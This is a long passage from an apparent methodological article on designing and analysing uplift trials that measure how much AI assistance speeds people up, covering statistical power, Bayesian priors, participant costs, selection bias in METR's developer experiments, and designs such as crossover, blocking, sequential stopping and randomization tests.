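Observed power can also make weaker evidence for no effect look stronger. A trial with a p-value of 0.06 has an observed power of 47%, and one with a p-value of 0.60 has 8%. A reader who trusts null results more when power is high would take the first trial as better evidence of no effect, although its result was much closer to significance.

Power for a stated effect differs from observed power. When Active Site's researchers calculated about 36% power for an odds ratio of 2, they took the base rate from the trial but chose the effect themselves, so the calculation used information that the p-value doesn't contain. It shows that a trial like this one would usually miss a doubling of the odds, and it helps in planning the next trial. Mayo (2019), a philosopher of statistics, draws this distinction in reply to Hoenig and Heisey and defends the reasoning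 that a null result counts against an effect of a given size if the test would very probably have detected it.

Hoenig and Heisey reject that reasoning too, and prefer confidence intervals. Suppose two trials both estimate a speed-up of 1.15x, one with a standard error of 0.10 and the other with 0.075. Neither result is significant (p = 0.16 and p = 0.06). The trials had 75% and 94% power, respectively, to detect a 1.3x speed-up. By the power argument, the second trial is strong evidence against a speed-up of 1.3x. But its confidence interval runs from 0.99x to 1.33x, so 1.3x is still compatible with the data, and nearly all the other compatible values are also speed-ups. The interval uses the trial's estimate, whereas power describes what the trial could be expected to find before anyone saw the data.

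### What a Bayesian analysis adds

A confidence interval does not say how probable it is that AI helps. A Bayesian analysis does, but it needs a prior, which describes how plausible each possible effect was before the trial. If the prior and the trial's estimate both follow bell curves in log time, the result is a weighted average of the two:

weight on the trial = prior variance / (prior variance + standard error²)

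The remaining weight goes to the center of the prior. A small trial has a large standard error, so the prior counts for more. The table shows what three people would conclude from an estimated speed-up of 1.9x, with the usual standard deviation of 0.7 between participants. Each entry gives the central estimate and the 95% credible interval.

| Prior | 12 people per arm | 100 people per arm |
|---|---|---|
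| Skeptical (center 1x, SD 0.2) | 1.23x (0.90x to 1.70x) | 1.67x (1.41x to 1.99x) |
| Open-minded (center 1x, SD 0.5) | 1.62x (1.00x to 2.64x) | 1.85x (1.53x to 2.24x) |
| Optimistic (center 2x, SD 0.5) | 1.92x (1.18x to 3.13x) | 1.90x (1.57x to 2.30x) |

All three would agree after the larger trial that AI gives a sizable speed-up. After the smaller one, the skeptic would still think a slowdown possible, and the optimist would have learned little except that their prior was close. METR's trial is closer to the larger one in this respect, because the skeptical prior would shrink its 19% slowdown only to about 16%.

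The reduction counteracts exaggeration. If the prior matches the distribution of true effect sizes, the Bayesian estimates are right on average, even among results selected for being significant. A badly chosen prior does not guarantee this.

Priors also affect how often a significant result is false. Kohavi and colleagues report a median success rate of about 10% across several organizations that test website changes. At that rate, with 80% power and the usual significance threshold, 22% of significant improvements would be false positives. With only 23% power, as in the example of a 10% effect, about half would be. The share should be lower for AI assistance, because a capable model is much more likely to change how people work than a new button shape is to change what they click.

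Website testers can base their priors on thousands of earlier experiments, but researchers who test AI assistance have few comparable trials, and those used older models. With a dozen people per arm, a single probability that AI helps can therefore depend more on the analyst's prior than on the trial's data. Publishing the estimate with its standard error, and results under several priors, lets readers see how much the prior matters.

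### Describing behavior or testing for an effect

Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that seeking statistical power makes no sense in uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and because success is too hard to measure. They want researchers to record in detail instead which mistakes people make at each step and how they use the AI.

Their best argument is that a few close observations can reveal something useful that a success rate would hide. While preparing their pilot, they noticed that a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. They could see where the model failed without a significance test, and the failure suggested a safeguard of having models refuse to give specific instructions for operating laboratory equipment. Walsh makes a related point about OpenAI's trial,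 in which participants who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, even correct ones. Their scores resembled those of people who knew nothing, and only reading the answers would distinguish the two groups.

But observing the AI arm cannot show how many people would have succeeded without AI. Differences in aptitude and motivation are also a reason to randomize more people, because they make a comparison of five against five so unreliable. Romero-Severson and colleagues reply that regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. But companies must decide whether to release a model, and some proposed rules for that decision depend on a number. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offers sample wording for safety reports that treats an uplift of at least 30 percentage points among novices as one of five signs of elevated concern. With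 five people per arm, the margin of error on a difference in success rates can exceed 50 points.

Romero-Severson and colleagues agree that larger studies are better, which narrows the disagreement. They call for one or more large experiments, possibly run by a consortium, whose findings developers could then turn into cheaper tests for each new model. They also recommend dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one. Every participant would then provide data on every segment, which would help a statistical comparison as much as a descriptive one.

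STREAM is a standard for how AI developers report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 formal criteria cover benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for the model. An appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. It recommends that researchers state what a study does and does not have the power to show, especially if a lack of resources kept it small. Otherwise, a reader who sees only "no significant uplift" cannot tell whether the trial would have detected a doubling of the success rate. Researchers can provide this information in a sentence or two, without recruiting more people.

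Disclosure alone doesn't make a weak trial informative, and McCaslin and colleagues say their standard concerns the quality of reporting rather than of the tests. A developer can also make a trial look powerful by stating its power for an implausibly large effect. Gelman and Carlin warn that researchers have a strong incentive to do this whenever someone requires a power calculation. Stating power for several effects, including the smallest one that would change a decision, makes this harder.

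*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to base the sample size on a power analysis. If no earlier trials suggest an effect size, they should plan for 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations and use the stricter significance threshold of 0.005. A parallel-group trial would then need about 170 people per arm to detect an effect of 0.4 with 80% power, and about 300 per arm to detect an effect of 0.3. A trial with 110 participants, the median in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues, would have only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 at that threshold. The guidelines also ask for interviews, screen recordings and chat logs to help explain how an effect came about.

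The argument for such strictness is that early studies set precedents in a new field, and false findings are hard to withdraw. Kohavi and colleagues cite a study of 42 students that claimed standing in a confident pose had hormonal benefits. A larger study did not confirm this, and the original study's lead author disowned the finding in 2016, but a talk promoting it has over 74 million views.

The recommended numbers may be out of reach for trials with experts. The guidelines acknowledge that some teams will struggle to meet their requirements, and that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. Using a stricter threshold without a larger sample also has drawbacks. In the example of a true 10% slowdown and a standard error of 0.079, moving from 0.05 to 0.005 cuts power from 23% to about 5% and raises the exaggeration ratio from 2.1 to 2.7. Trials would also miss more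 real effects, which OpenAI considered the more serious error in safety testing. To reduce these problems, the guidelines recommend reporting exact p-values and confidence intervals, and using labels such as "suggestive" and "strong" instead of pass or fail. A safety team could then act on suggestive evidence of a dangerous effect without claiming to have established it.

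## What specialist participants cost and why some decline to take part

A researcher who pays members of the public $8 a session can afford the 170 people per arm that the proposed guidelines imply. With specialists, the researcher may run out of money or willing, qualified participants before reaching that number.

### Fixed costs and costs per participant

Some of a trial's costs are the same however many people take part, and the rest grow with each person:

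cost = fixed costs + participants × (hours × hourly pay + recruitment + materials)

The fixed costs include designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethics approval and paying the staff who run the trial. Researchers also have to recruit extra people to allow for dropout. In Active Site's trial, 25 of the 153 beginners left early or missed too many sessions. At that rate, a team that wants 150 people to attend throughout has to start with about 180.

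Active Site's $1.9 million budget comes to about $12,400 per participant. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes in an article for METR that most of the costs were fixed. The advertised pay supports this. *Chemistry Specialist* (2025), a notice posted for the trial by the recruitment company Mercor, offered $333 a week and a $1,000 bonus for finishing. That is $5,000 per person for the planned twelve weeks, but the trial ran for eight, which would come to about $3,700 at the same rates. Pay for participants was therefore at most 30 to 40% of the budget, though the cost of cells, chemicals and DNA sequencing also grows with the number of people.

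The average of $12,400 thus overstates the cost of adding one more beginner. If each extra person had cost $5,000 in pay and materials, doubling the number of participants would have raised the trial's cost by 40%, from $1.9 million to about $2.7 million, and reduced the standard error by 29%.

Righetti argues that the main barrier to more such trials is a shortage of skilled staff, especially people good at operations. Four people spent more than a year on this one. He says the trial cost about as much as well-known biology benchmarks, and he puts one of those at $0.4 million and another at $2.9 million. A developer can rerun a benchmark on each new model, though Righetti says models now beat most benchmarks within months.

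He also says that adding another AI model is straightforward once the participants are there. That is true if everyone in the AI arm may choose among the models, as they could in this trial. Measuring each model separately is harder because fewer participants use each one. If Active Site had split its 77 AI users between two models, the standard error for each model's comparison with the no-AI arm would have been about 22% larger. Testing another model after a trial ends means recruiting a whole new group of participants. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that reviewers ask for this as if a trial were a benchmark. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running.

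Righetti's article also advertises jobs at Active Site, so he is not a neutral judge of whether staff are the bottleneck. But the figures for trials with beginners support his view. He expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder, because the teams are harder to recruit, success at novel research is harder to define, and research with dangerous uses needs closer oversight.

Pay also matters much more with experts. Active Site's participants each had 156 hours of laboratory time. Paying them $150 an hour would have cost $23,400 per person, or $3.6 million for all 153, nearly twice the cost of the whole trial. METR's first trial of programmers was affordable because it was short. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, which they say was 29% of all the hours worked, so the 16 developers worked about 490 hours. At $150 an hour, that comes to $74,000,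 plus at most $12,000 for calls, interviews and drawing up task lists. Each developer cost about $5,000, the same amount Mercor offered a beginner for a summer in its notice.

### What experts charge

Recruitment notices give a rough idea of pay. Mercor's *STEM Uplift Trials ($40/h)* sought science and engineering graduates with no laboratory experience for 16 hours of work over two days. Mercor's *Biology PhD (Virus Trial)* sought biologists with a doctorate and at least five years in a laboratory, and said half would work with an AI assistant. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, hires biologists to complete tasks so it can compare its tools with human experts. Mercor's *Biology Expert (PhD)* is instead for writing hard problems for an AI company.

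| Participants | Work | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering graduates | Uplift trial | $40 |
| Biologists with or studying for a higher degree | Human comparison for AI tools | $50 to $100 |
| Biologists with doctorates | Writing problems for an AI company | $80 to $90 |
| Biologists with doctorates and 5 years in a laboratory | AI assistance trial | $100 plus performance incentives |
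| Open-source programmers, early 2025 | METR's first trial | $150 |
| Open-source programmers, late 2025 | METR's second trial | $50 |

At these rates, paying a hundred biologists with doctorates for two eight-hour days would cost $160,000, compared with $64,000 for a hundred graduates. An AI company or a government could afford that, but finding a hundred biologists with doctorates who qualify may be harder. Mercor offered up to $750 for referring a biologist with a doctorate to its trial, and up to $250 for referring a graduate.

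Estimates for AI researchers and security specialists are much rougher. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the cost of 50 one-hour tasks with software engineers at around $10,000 for each new AI model, and possibly ten times that with experts in AI research or cybersecurity. The higher figure works out to $2,000 an hour, about 13 times what METR paid experienced programmers. It is a guess, not an advertised rate, and may be closer to what an expert's hour is worth to an employer than to what a volunteer would accept.

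Experts weigh taking part in a trial against other uses of their time. A biologist can earn $80 to $90 an hour writing problems for an AI company. The trial pays $100, but participants are recorded on video and have a 50% chance of being assigned to work without the AI assistant.

The form of payment can also distort a trial. METR paid developers by the hour. It had considered a bonus for each completed task to encourage fast work, but developers might then have split jobs into smaller pieces to collect more bonuses, or lowered their standards to finish sooner.

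### METR's late-2025 experiment

In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer AI tools and more developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the researchers no longer trust its design. The method was largely the same as in the first trial, but METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined. They had a median of ten years' experience and supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. The new recruits' projects were more varied than those in the first trial, and some were smaller and less mature.

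| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Speed-up ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Neither result is significant, and the gap between the two groups is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives a time saving of about 6%, which matches the speed-up TFD calculated for the whole sample. The interval for this combined estimate runs from roughly 16% less time to 5% more.

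The intervals imply a combined standard error of about 0.058 in log time. The formula for the first trial would give 0.042 for 800 tasks with a standard deviation of 0.6 between tasks. The difference could come from more varied projects, noisier time records, or standard errors that allow for differences between developers.

The returning developers' −18% is hard to compare with the +19% from the first trial, because six of the original 16 developers are missing from the second figure and the tasks may differ too. This is so even though the change is about 2.3 standard errors, which would normally count as significant. METR believes, mostly from conversations with developers, that AI probably helped them more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls the experiment only very weak evidence of how much more.

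Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to join or to continue. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said in surveys that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it, for fear of being randomly assigned to do them without AI. Another likened working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

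METR thinks developers became choosier mainly because they expected more from AI after tools that carry out whole tasks came into wide use during 2025, and that the pay cut probably contributed. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because both the tools and the pay changed between the trials. If METR had offered $150 to a random half of the people it approached and $50 to the rest, the difference in refusals would have shown how much pay affected people's willingness to take part.

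### Why a larger sample would not remove the bias

Refusing to join and holding back tasks both happen before the coin flip. The comparison is therefore still fair for the tasks that remain, but those are probably the ones on which AI helps least. In log time, the estimate falls short of the average for all the work by

shortfall = share missing × (average speed-up in the missing work − average speed-up in the included work)

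This formula does not include the number of participants. Suppose developers hold back 30% of their tasks from the trial, and AI makes those tasks 2x faster but the others only 1.1x faster. The average speed-up for all the tasks is 1.32x, but the trial measures 1.1x. If a trial of 100 tasks gives that estimate, its 95% interval runs from about 0.87x to 1.39x, which includes the true average. With 8,000 tasks, the interval runs from 1.07x to 1.13x, which excludes the true average even though the larger trial looks far more trustworthy.

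(The 30% in this example is a share of tasks. METR's survey result is the share of developers who held back at least one task, and METR thinks that only a minority of tasks and developers are missing.)

A power calculation also overstates the benefit of low pay because it doesn't include any bias that low pay introduces. The first trial spent $74,000 on 246 two-hour tasks at $150 an hour. At $50 an hour, the same money would buy 738 tasks, which would lower the standard error from 0.077 to 0.044 and the minimum detectable effect from 1.24x to 1.13x. But if the lower pay introduced a bias of more than about 6%, the larger trial's estimates would typically be further from the truth than the smaller trial's, despite their much narrower confidence intervals.

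After tasks were randomly assigned, some developers were also less likely to finish those they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the tasks that turn out to be longest, the average time without AI is too short, and AI looks less helpful than it is. The regression corrects for this only where the developer had forecast a long task. In Active Site's trial, by contrast, 64 people in each arm met the attendance requirement. Different kinds of people may still have left each arm, but the equal numbers make a large bias less likely.

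METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound on the true speed-up. The direction seems right if developers have some idea of where AI will save them time. The first trial gives some reason to think they do, because AI did not slow developers down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings. But other problems could push the estimate either way. Developers who ran an AI agent in the background often worked on something else while they waited, and some found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Their reported times could understate the speed-up by including all the waiting, or overstate it by leaving out the effort of checking on the agent. Some also said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote.

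*cyborg evals*, another LessWrong essay, raises a problem with the opposite effect. Engineers who now depend on AI may work more slowly without it than engineers did before these tools existed. Suppose a task took eight hours in 2024, and today takes the same person 20 hours without AI and five hours with it. A trial today would find a 4x speed-up, although the work is only 1.6x faster than in 2024. The 4x figure is right for a manager deciding whether to take the tool away, but it exaggerates how much faster software development has become.

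METR suggests shorter and more intense experiments, possibly with higher pay, because people may put up with a few days without AI more readily than a few months. It also considered assigning each developer to use AI on every task or on none. This would give developers less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part, and the trial would have less power. In its November 2026 pilot, METR avoided the problem by giving every participant an AI model.

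### When few people qualify

When a trial needs people with a rare skill, researchers often recruit similar people instead. One researcher who recruited law students instead of lawyers told Paskov and colleagues that lawyers' time cost too much. Becker and colleagues note that earlier studies of generative AI tended to find larger benefits for less experienced workers, so the students could easily gain more than lawyers would. Recruiting more students would only measure the students' speed-up more precisely.

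Safety researchers also can't recruit the attackers they are worried about, however much they offer, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's. Mercor's virus trial excluded anyone with significant virology experience. That makes sense for testing whether AI can make up for missing specialist knowledge, but the result may not apply to attackers who already have it.

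Some researchers prefer a small, carefully chosen group, whose members vary less and are more likely to stay to the end. This makes the trial more precise, but its result applies less widely. If the standard deviation of log time is 0.5 instead of 0.7, researchers need only about half as many participants for the same power. But if they reduce the variation by choosing only experts who are already good with AI, they also change the effect they are measuring.

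#### Using the same people again

When the pool is small, researchers are tempted to invite previous participants back. A change in the results is then less likely to come from a change in who took part, but the participants themselves change over time. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a group would perform differently after six months simply because its members had become more familiar with AI. Ten of METR's 16 developers returned, but comparing their earlier and later results doesn't separate improvement in the tools from the developers' own practice with them.

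Returning participants also add less information about experts in general than new ones do. When AI's effect on log time varies between developers with a standard deviation of 0.3, a sample of 16 leaves a standard error of 0.075. If those personal differences persist, a second trial with the same 16 people does not reduce that error, whereas 16 new people would bring the total to 32 and the error down to 0.053. If a trial uses fixed tasks, anyone who has already done them is unsuitable.

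#### Participants who know one another

People in a narrow field often know each other, and referral payments can bring more acquaintances into a trial. Someone in the AI arm may then pass on a useful method to a colleague in the no-AI arm. Paskov and colleagues call this spillover, and distinguish it from contamination, in which people in the no-AI arm use AI themselves. Both usually make the arms more alike. Suppose AI gives a 1.5x speed-up, and the no-AI arm gains a fifth of that benefit (in log time) through conversation. The trial would then measure a speed-up of about 1.38x and need 56% more participants for the same power. Even with those extra participants, the estimate would still be too low.

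Active Site took several steps to prevent this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that the two arms worked in separate rooms and that participants used pseudonyms. The researchers supplied the computers, blocked email and messaging, let people read online forums but not post on them, and forbade studying at home. In the exit survey, four of the 76 people in the no-AI arm said they had occasionally used AI for the study, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

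Such rules are practical for beginners who come to one laboratory for four hours a day, but would be hard to impose on security researchers who share an office or developers who review each other's code. Researchers can recruit from many places so that fewer participants know one another, but this requires a large pool. Some people whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed also suggested an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing pay or facing any other penalty. Analysts can then exclude the affected data.

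#### Who has the time

In most of the 16 studies discussed in those interviews, researchers used convenience samples, recruiting whoever they could reach through partner organizations, social media or direct approaches. For the Active Site trial, Mercor advertised for people who were free for four hours every weekday from early June to late August and had a grade point average above 3.5. About 81% of the participants were undergraduates. Someone with a full-time job could hardly have taken part, and the grade requirement, if Active Site enforced it, would have favored people who learn quickly from written material.

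Experts with time to spare may be between jobs, early in their careers or unusually curious about AI. The busiest specialists are probably the least likely to give a trial 20 hours, and they may also use AI differently, such as by handing over more of their routine work. Higher pay would attract some of them, but others may care less about an hourly fee than about whether they can do their own work during the trial. METR's trial allowed this by having developers choose tasks they already wanted to do.

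## Trial designs that need fewer experts

When METR gave up on its second experiment in February 2026, it listed giving every developer the same fixed task as one alternative. It did this in a November 2026 pilot, where everyone had an AI model, randomly assigned as either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes an AI model (trains an existing model further). Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8x speed-up. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its research posts.

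Every participant in this design contributes a result, because nobody has to finish the task, and the time limit caps the cost of each participant. The speed-up is the horizontal distance between two curves of performance against hours worked, so it depends on how steep the curves are. Suppose each doubling of the hours cuts the script's running time by 20%. A 1.8x speed-up then means that the running time is about 17% shorter for the newer model's users than for the other group. If each doubling cuts the running time by only 5%, the same speed-up reflects a difference of about 4%. A chance error of 5% in one group's average result would change the speed-up by about 17% in the first case and by a factor of about two in the second. Such a trial therefore needs a task on which people are still making good progress when the time runs out.

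### Comparing one model with another

In METR's second experiment, many developers stayed away or held back tasks because they didn't want to work without AI. Giving both arms a model removes that reason. Researchers can also, at least in principle, hide which model each person is using, whereas participants always know whether they have AI. Hiding the model reduces the risk that participants work harder because they expect the new tool to help.

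Comparing a newer model with an older one doesn't measure the gain over working without AI. A model that makes people 1.8x faster than an older one could still leave them slower than they would be alone, if the older one slowed them down enough. Researchers can try to estimate the gain over no AI by multiplying ratios. If an earlier trial found that the older model gives a 1.3x speed-up over no AI, the newer one would give about 2.3x. But the result is only meaningful if both trials used similar people and tasks, and the errors accumulate. If each comparison has a standard error of 0.2 in log time, a chain of four has a standard error of 0.4, so the 95% interval extends by a factor of 2.2 in either direction.

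Comparing two successive models makes recruitment easier, but the models may differ less from each other than AI does from no AI. Halving an effect measured in log time quadruples the required sample size.

The choice of task can favor the newer model, because AI companies have good reason to train models on clear, valuable tasks that a computer can check, and those tasks are also the most convenient for a trial. Participants' familiarity can favor the older model, since they have usually had more practice with it. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that people often fail to distinguish how well users do with a model today from how well they would do after a few years of learning to use it. A trial run soon after a model's release measures only how well users do at that time.

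Sometimes an outside event lets researchers make the comparison without recruiting anyone. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, describes a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard about a US export-control order that cut off access to Fable 5 on June 12, 2026. For about two and a half weeks, developers who had been using it went back to an older model, mostly Opus 4.8. Their projects accepted their changes at almost the same rate as before.

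This result doesn't contradict METR's 1.8x. Opus 4.8 is newer than the model in the pilot, and the number of accepted changes depends on reviewers and on what people choose to work on, as well as on how fast they work. Becker and colleagues distrusted such counts for similar reasons. The result is better evidence than a comparison of people who prefer different models, because the developers did not choose when the cut-off happened. But nobody randomized the cut-off, so anything else that changed in those weeks could have hidden an effect.

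Studies that use records of ordinary work don't need volunteers either. Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code to look for an upper bound on productivity gains, according to METR's list of research notes, *Notas de investigación*. A transcript shows what someone did with AI, but the analyst still has to estimate how long the work would have taken without it.

### Adjusting for a baseline measure

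Researchers can account for some of the spread between participants by measuring something beforehand that correlates with the outcome, such as speed on a warm-up task, and including it in the regression. With a correlation of ρ, this multiplies both the unexplained variance and the required sample size by 1 − ρ².

| Correlation with the outcome | Required sample | Smallest detectable speed-up, 12 per arm |
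|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.31x |
| 0.3 | 91% | 2.2x |
| 0.5 | 75% | 2.1x |
| 0.7 | 51% | 1.8x |
| 0.9 | 19% | 1.4x |

A correlation of 0.7 between warm-up tasks and the outcome roughly halves the sample needed, but warm-up tasks rarely correlate that strongly. In the running example, people differ by 0.36 in log time and luck on any one task adds 0.6, so two tasks by the same person have a correlation of only 0.26, which reduces the sample by 7%. Even with an unlimited number of warm-up tasks, the correlation with a single later task can't exceed 0.51, because warm-up tasks can't predict the luck on that task. If the outcome is also an average over several tasks, luck affects both averages less. With about seven tasks before random assignment and seven after it, the correlation reaches 0.7.

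Forecasts like those in METR's first trial can do better because they also contain information about the task. But when everyone does the same task, the difficulty doesn't vary, so a forecast mostly contains information about the person.

Each additional baseline measure also uses up some of the data, because the analysis has to correct for small chance differences between the arms on that measure. In a 24-person trial, one useless measure raises the variance by about 5% and five raise it by about 31%, which is like losing nearly a quarter of the participants. A single warm-up task, with its 7% saving, would therefore barely help.

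Researchers must take these measurements before random assignment. Adjusting for something that AI can change, such as how many approaches a participant tried, could remove part of the effect they want to measure. They must also choose the adjustment in advance, because trying several and keeping the most favorable one makes false positives more likely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this kind of undeclared flexibility in analysis among the threats to a trial's statistical conclusions.

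### Pairing and blocking

Researchers can also use baseline information when they assign people to arms. In a blocked design, they group similar participants and randomize within each group, so that each arm gets its share of every group. In a paired design, each group has two people. Researchers can rank participants by warm-up speed, pair the fastest with the second fastest, the third with the fourth, and so on, then flip a coin to decide which member of each pair goes to which arm.

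Blocking mostly protects against an unlucky split. Suppose 8 of the 24 participants are veterans. If the researchers divide everyone at random into two arms of 12, there is about a 19% chance that one arm gets at least six of the veterans. Blocking guarantees four in each arm. On average, blocking improves precision about as much as adjusting for the same measure in a regression. Blocking on warm-up speed and then adjusting for it therefore does not reduce the required sample size twice.

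Pairing people on a trait unrelated to the outcome slightly reduces power. With 12 pairs, the analyst has only 12 differences from which to estimate the spread, and the minimum detectable effect rises by about 5% in log time. Dropout reduces power more. If 16% of people leave, as in Active Site's trial, about 30% of pairs lose at least one member, and an analysis that compares people only within pairs also discards the remaining partner's data. Larger blocks avoid most of this loss.

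Small blocks also make assignments predictable. If tasks are randomized in pairs and a developer is assigned AI for the first task in a pair, the developer knows that the second will be without it. In METR's second experiment, developers would then have known exactly when to hold back a task. Researchers can prevent this by collecting the full list of tasks before randomizing any.

### Crossover designs

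In a crossover trial, each participant works under both conditions, and chance decides which comes first. It is the simplest kind of within-person trial. Compared with a parallel-group trial with one task per person, it needs this share of the people:

people needed = (1 − r) / 2

If the correlation r between one person's two log times is 0.26, a crossover trial needs 37% as many people as a trial with two separate arms, so 24 people provide as much information as 65. With 24 people, the minimum detectable effect falls from 2.3x to about 1.7x. But each person does two tasks, so the total number of tasks falls by only about 26%. The design is most useful when experts are hard to find but willing to stay once recruited.

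People usually get faster with practice or slower as they tire. If half start with AI and half without, these effects change both conditions equally and cancel out of the average. Carry-over, the effect of the first condition on performance in the second, does not cancel, because it depends on which condition came first. Suppose AI gives a 1.5x speed-up, and people who use it first pick up methods that make them 1.2x faster on the task they later do without it. Half of the times without AI are then too short, and the trial will on average measure a 1.37x speed-up, however many people take part.

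A small trial also cannot reliably detect carry-over. The test compares total time between people who had AI first and people who had it second, so it includes all the variation between people that the crossover was meant to remove. With 24 participants, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting carry-over only if the carry-over changes working speed nearly fourfold. An analyst who suspects carry-over can restrict the analysis to each person's first task, but that leaves only 12 people per arm.

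In medical crossover trials, researchers often leave a gap between treatments so that the first drug can wear off. A gap is less useful in trials of AI assistance because people don't reliably forget a good idea. A crossover trial also needs at least two tasks, because someone who has spent eight hours speeding up a script knows most of the answer. A trial with METR's single fixed task therefore has to use separate groups. With two tasks, researchers should randomize which task each person does with AI and which without, so that an easier task doesn't favor either condition.

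### Stopping early

A trial planned for a modest effect is larger than necessary if the true effect is large. In a sequential design, researchers analyze the data at planned points and stop if the result is already clear. They can't use the ordinary 0.05 threshold each time, because every look is another chance for a false positive. Two looks at that threshold raise the false positive rate to about 8%, and five raise it to 14%.

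Stricter thresholds keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. For a trial with two looks at the data, the commonly used O'Brien–Fleming rule requires a p-value below about 0.005 halfway through and below about 0.048 at the end. Because the final threshold is almost unchanged, the trial loses very little power.

In a trial planned for 50 people per arm, with one look after 25 per arm, the estimated speed-up must exceed about 1.74x for the trial to stop at the halfway look. If AI truly doubles speed, the trial stops there about 76% of the time and uses 62 people on average instead of 100. If the true speed-up is 1.5x, it stops early only 23% of the time and uses 89 people on average. If AI has no effect, the trial nearly always runs to the end, unless the researchers have also planned to stop when a significant result has become very unlikely. Stopping for that reason doesn't add false positives,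 but it sometimes ends a trial that would have reached a significant result.

Stopping early also tends to exaggerate the effect, because only a large estimate can trigger a stop. Researchers can report an estimate that corrects for the stopping rule, but its confidence interval is still wider than one from the full sample.

Sequential designs save money only if participants arrive in batches. Active Site's participants all worked during the same summer, so an interim analysis would have come too late to avoid recruiting many of them. Running a trial in batches takes longer, and the AI may change in the meantime. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version for the whole trial, but researchers who use a company's model don't fully control which version is available. For example, researchers running a trial with Fable 5 in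 June 2026 would have lost access to it partway through.

### Exact randomization tests

The t-test assumes that average log times closely follow a bell curve, which is hard to check with a dozen people per arm. A randomization test avoids this assumption by applying the reasoning of Fisher's exact test to completion times. The analyst keeps the times fixed, goes through every way the participants could have been assigned, and calculates the difference between the arms each time. The p-value is the share of assignments that give a difference at least as large as the one observed.

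With 24 people in two equal arms, there are about 2.7 million possible assignments, which a computer can list or sample. The smallest trials have so few possible assignments that no result could be significant at the 0.05 level. Three people per arm allow 20 assignments, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.10. Four per arm allow 70, which lowers the minimum to 0.029. If a coin flip decides the assignment within each pair, the minimum is 0.063 with five pairs and 0.031 with six. Reaching a threshold of 0.005 takes at least nine pairs.

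The test has to follow the trial's randomization procedure. If the researchers randomized within pairs, the analyst may only swap people within pairs. To get a confidence interval, the analyst assumes the same speed-up for everyone, say 1.2x, removes it from the AI arm's times and repeats the test. The 95% interval contains every speed-up that the test does not reject.

None of this adds information about the effect. When times follow a bell curve on the log scale, a randomization test has about the same power as a t-test. Its advantage is that it keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% even when one participant takes 13 hours.

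### Pooling tasks, trials and participants

Researchers can combine several trials in a hierarchical model, much as Active Site's researchers pooled their five tasks. The gain depends on how much the true effects vary between trials.

Suppose many earlier trials have established an average speed-up of 1.3x, with a standard deviation of 0.31 between trials in log time. A new trial with 12 participants per arm has a standard error of 0.29. Combining it with the earlier evidence lowers the standard error to 0.21, as if the trial had 44 participants instead of 24. If the standard deviation between trials is only 0.22, the combined result is as precise as one from a trial with about 65 participants.

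The risk is that the new trial tests something the earlier ones did not. If a new model makes people 3x faster, the combined estimate would average about 2.0x in the first case and 1.8x in the second. The more the estimate relies on earlier trials, the more slowly it reflects a real improvement in AI. The two standard deviations are the economic and medical figures from *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, the Bayesian reanalysis of METR's first trial.

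Research groups can also pool participants by using the same tasks, instructions and scoring. Standardized task libraries are one of nine kinds of solution that Paskov and colleagues drew from their interviews. If four groups each recruit 24 people, the smallest speed-up they could detect together is 1.5x, compared with 2.3x for one group alone. Each group needs both an AI arm and a control arm, so that differences between the groups' participants aren't mistaken for an effect of AI. If the true effect varies between groups with a standard deviation of 0.22, the smallest detectable average effect across such groups rises to about 1.7x. It rises somewhat further because four groups give a poor estimate of that variation.

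A library could also store the times of people who worked without AI. Comparing the times of 12 new participants who have AI with 100 stored times gives a standard error of 0.21, smaller than the 0.29 from a new randomized trial of 24 people. But this comparison is not randomized. The new participants may be more skilled than the old ones, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from AI.

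Shared tasks become less useful with repeated use because participants may have seen them before and published solutions may end up in a new model's training data. Any flaw in a task also affects every trial that uses it. One researcher who spoke to Paskov and colleagues worried that the practice networks in a cybersecurity study did not resemble real ones closely enough. Pooling more participants on those networks would not have addressed that concern.

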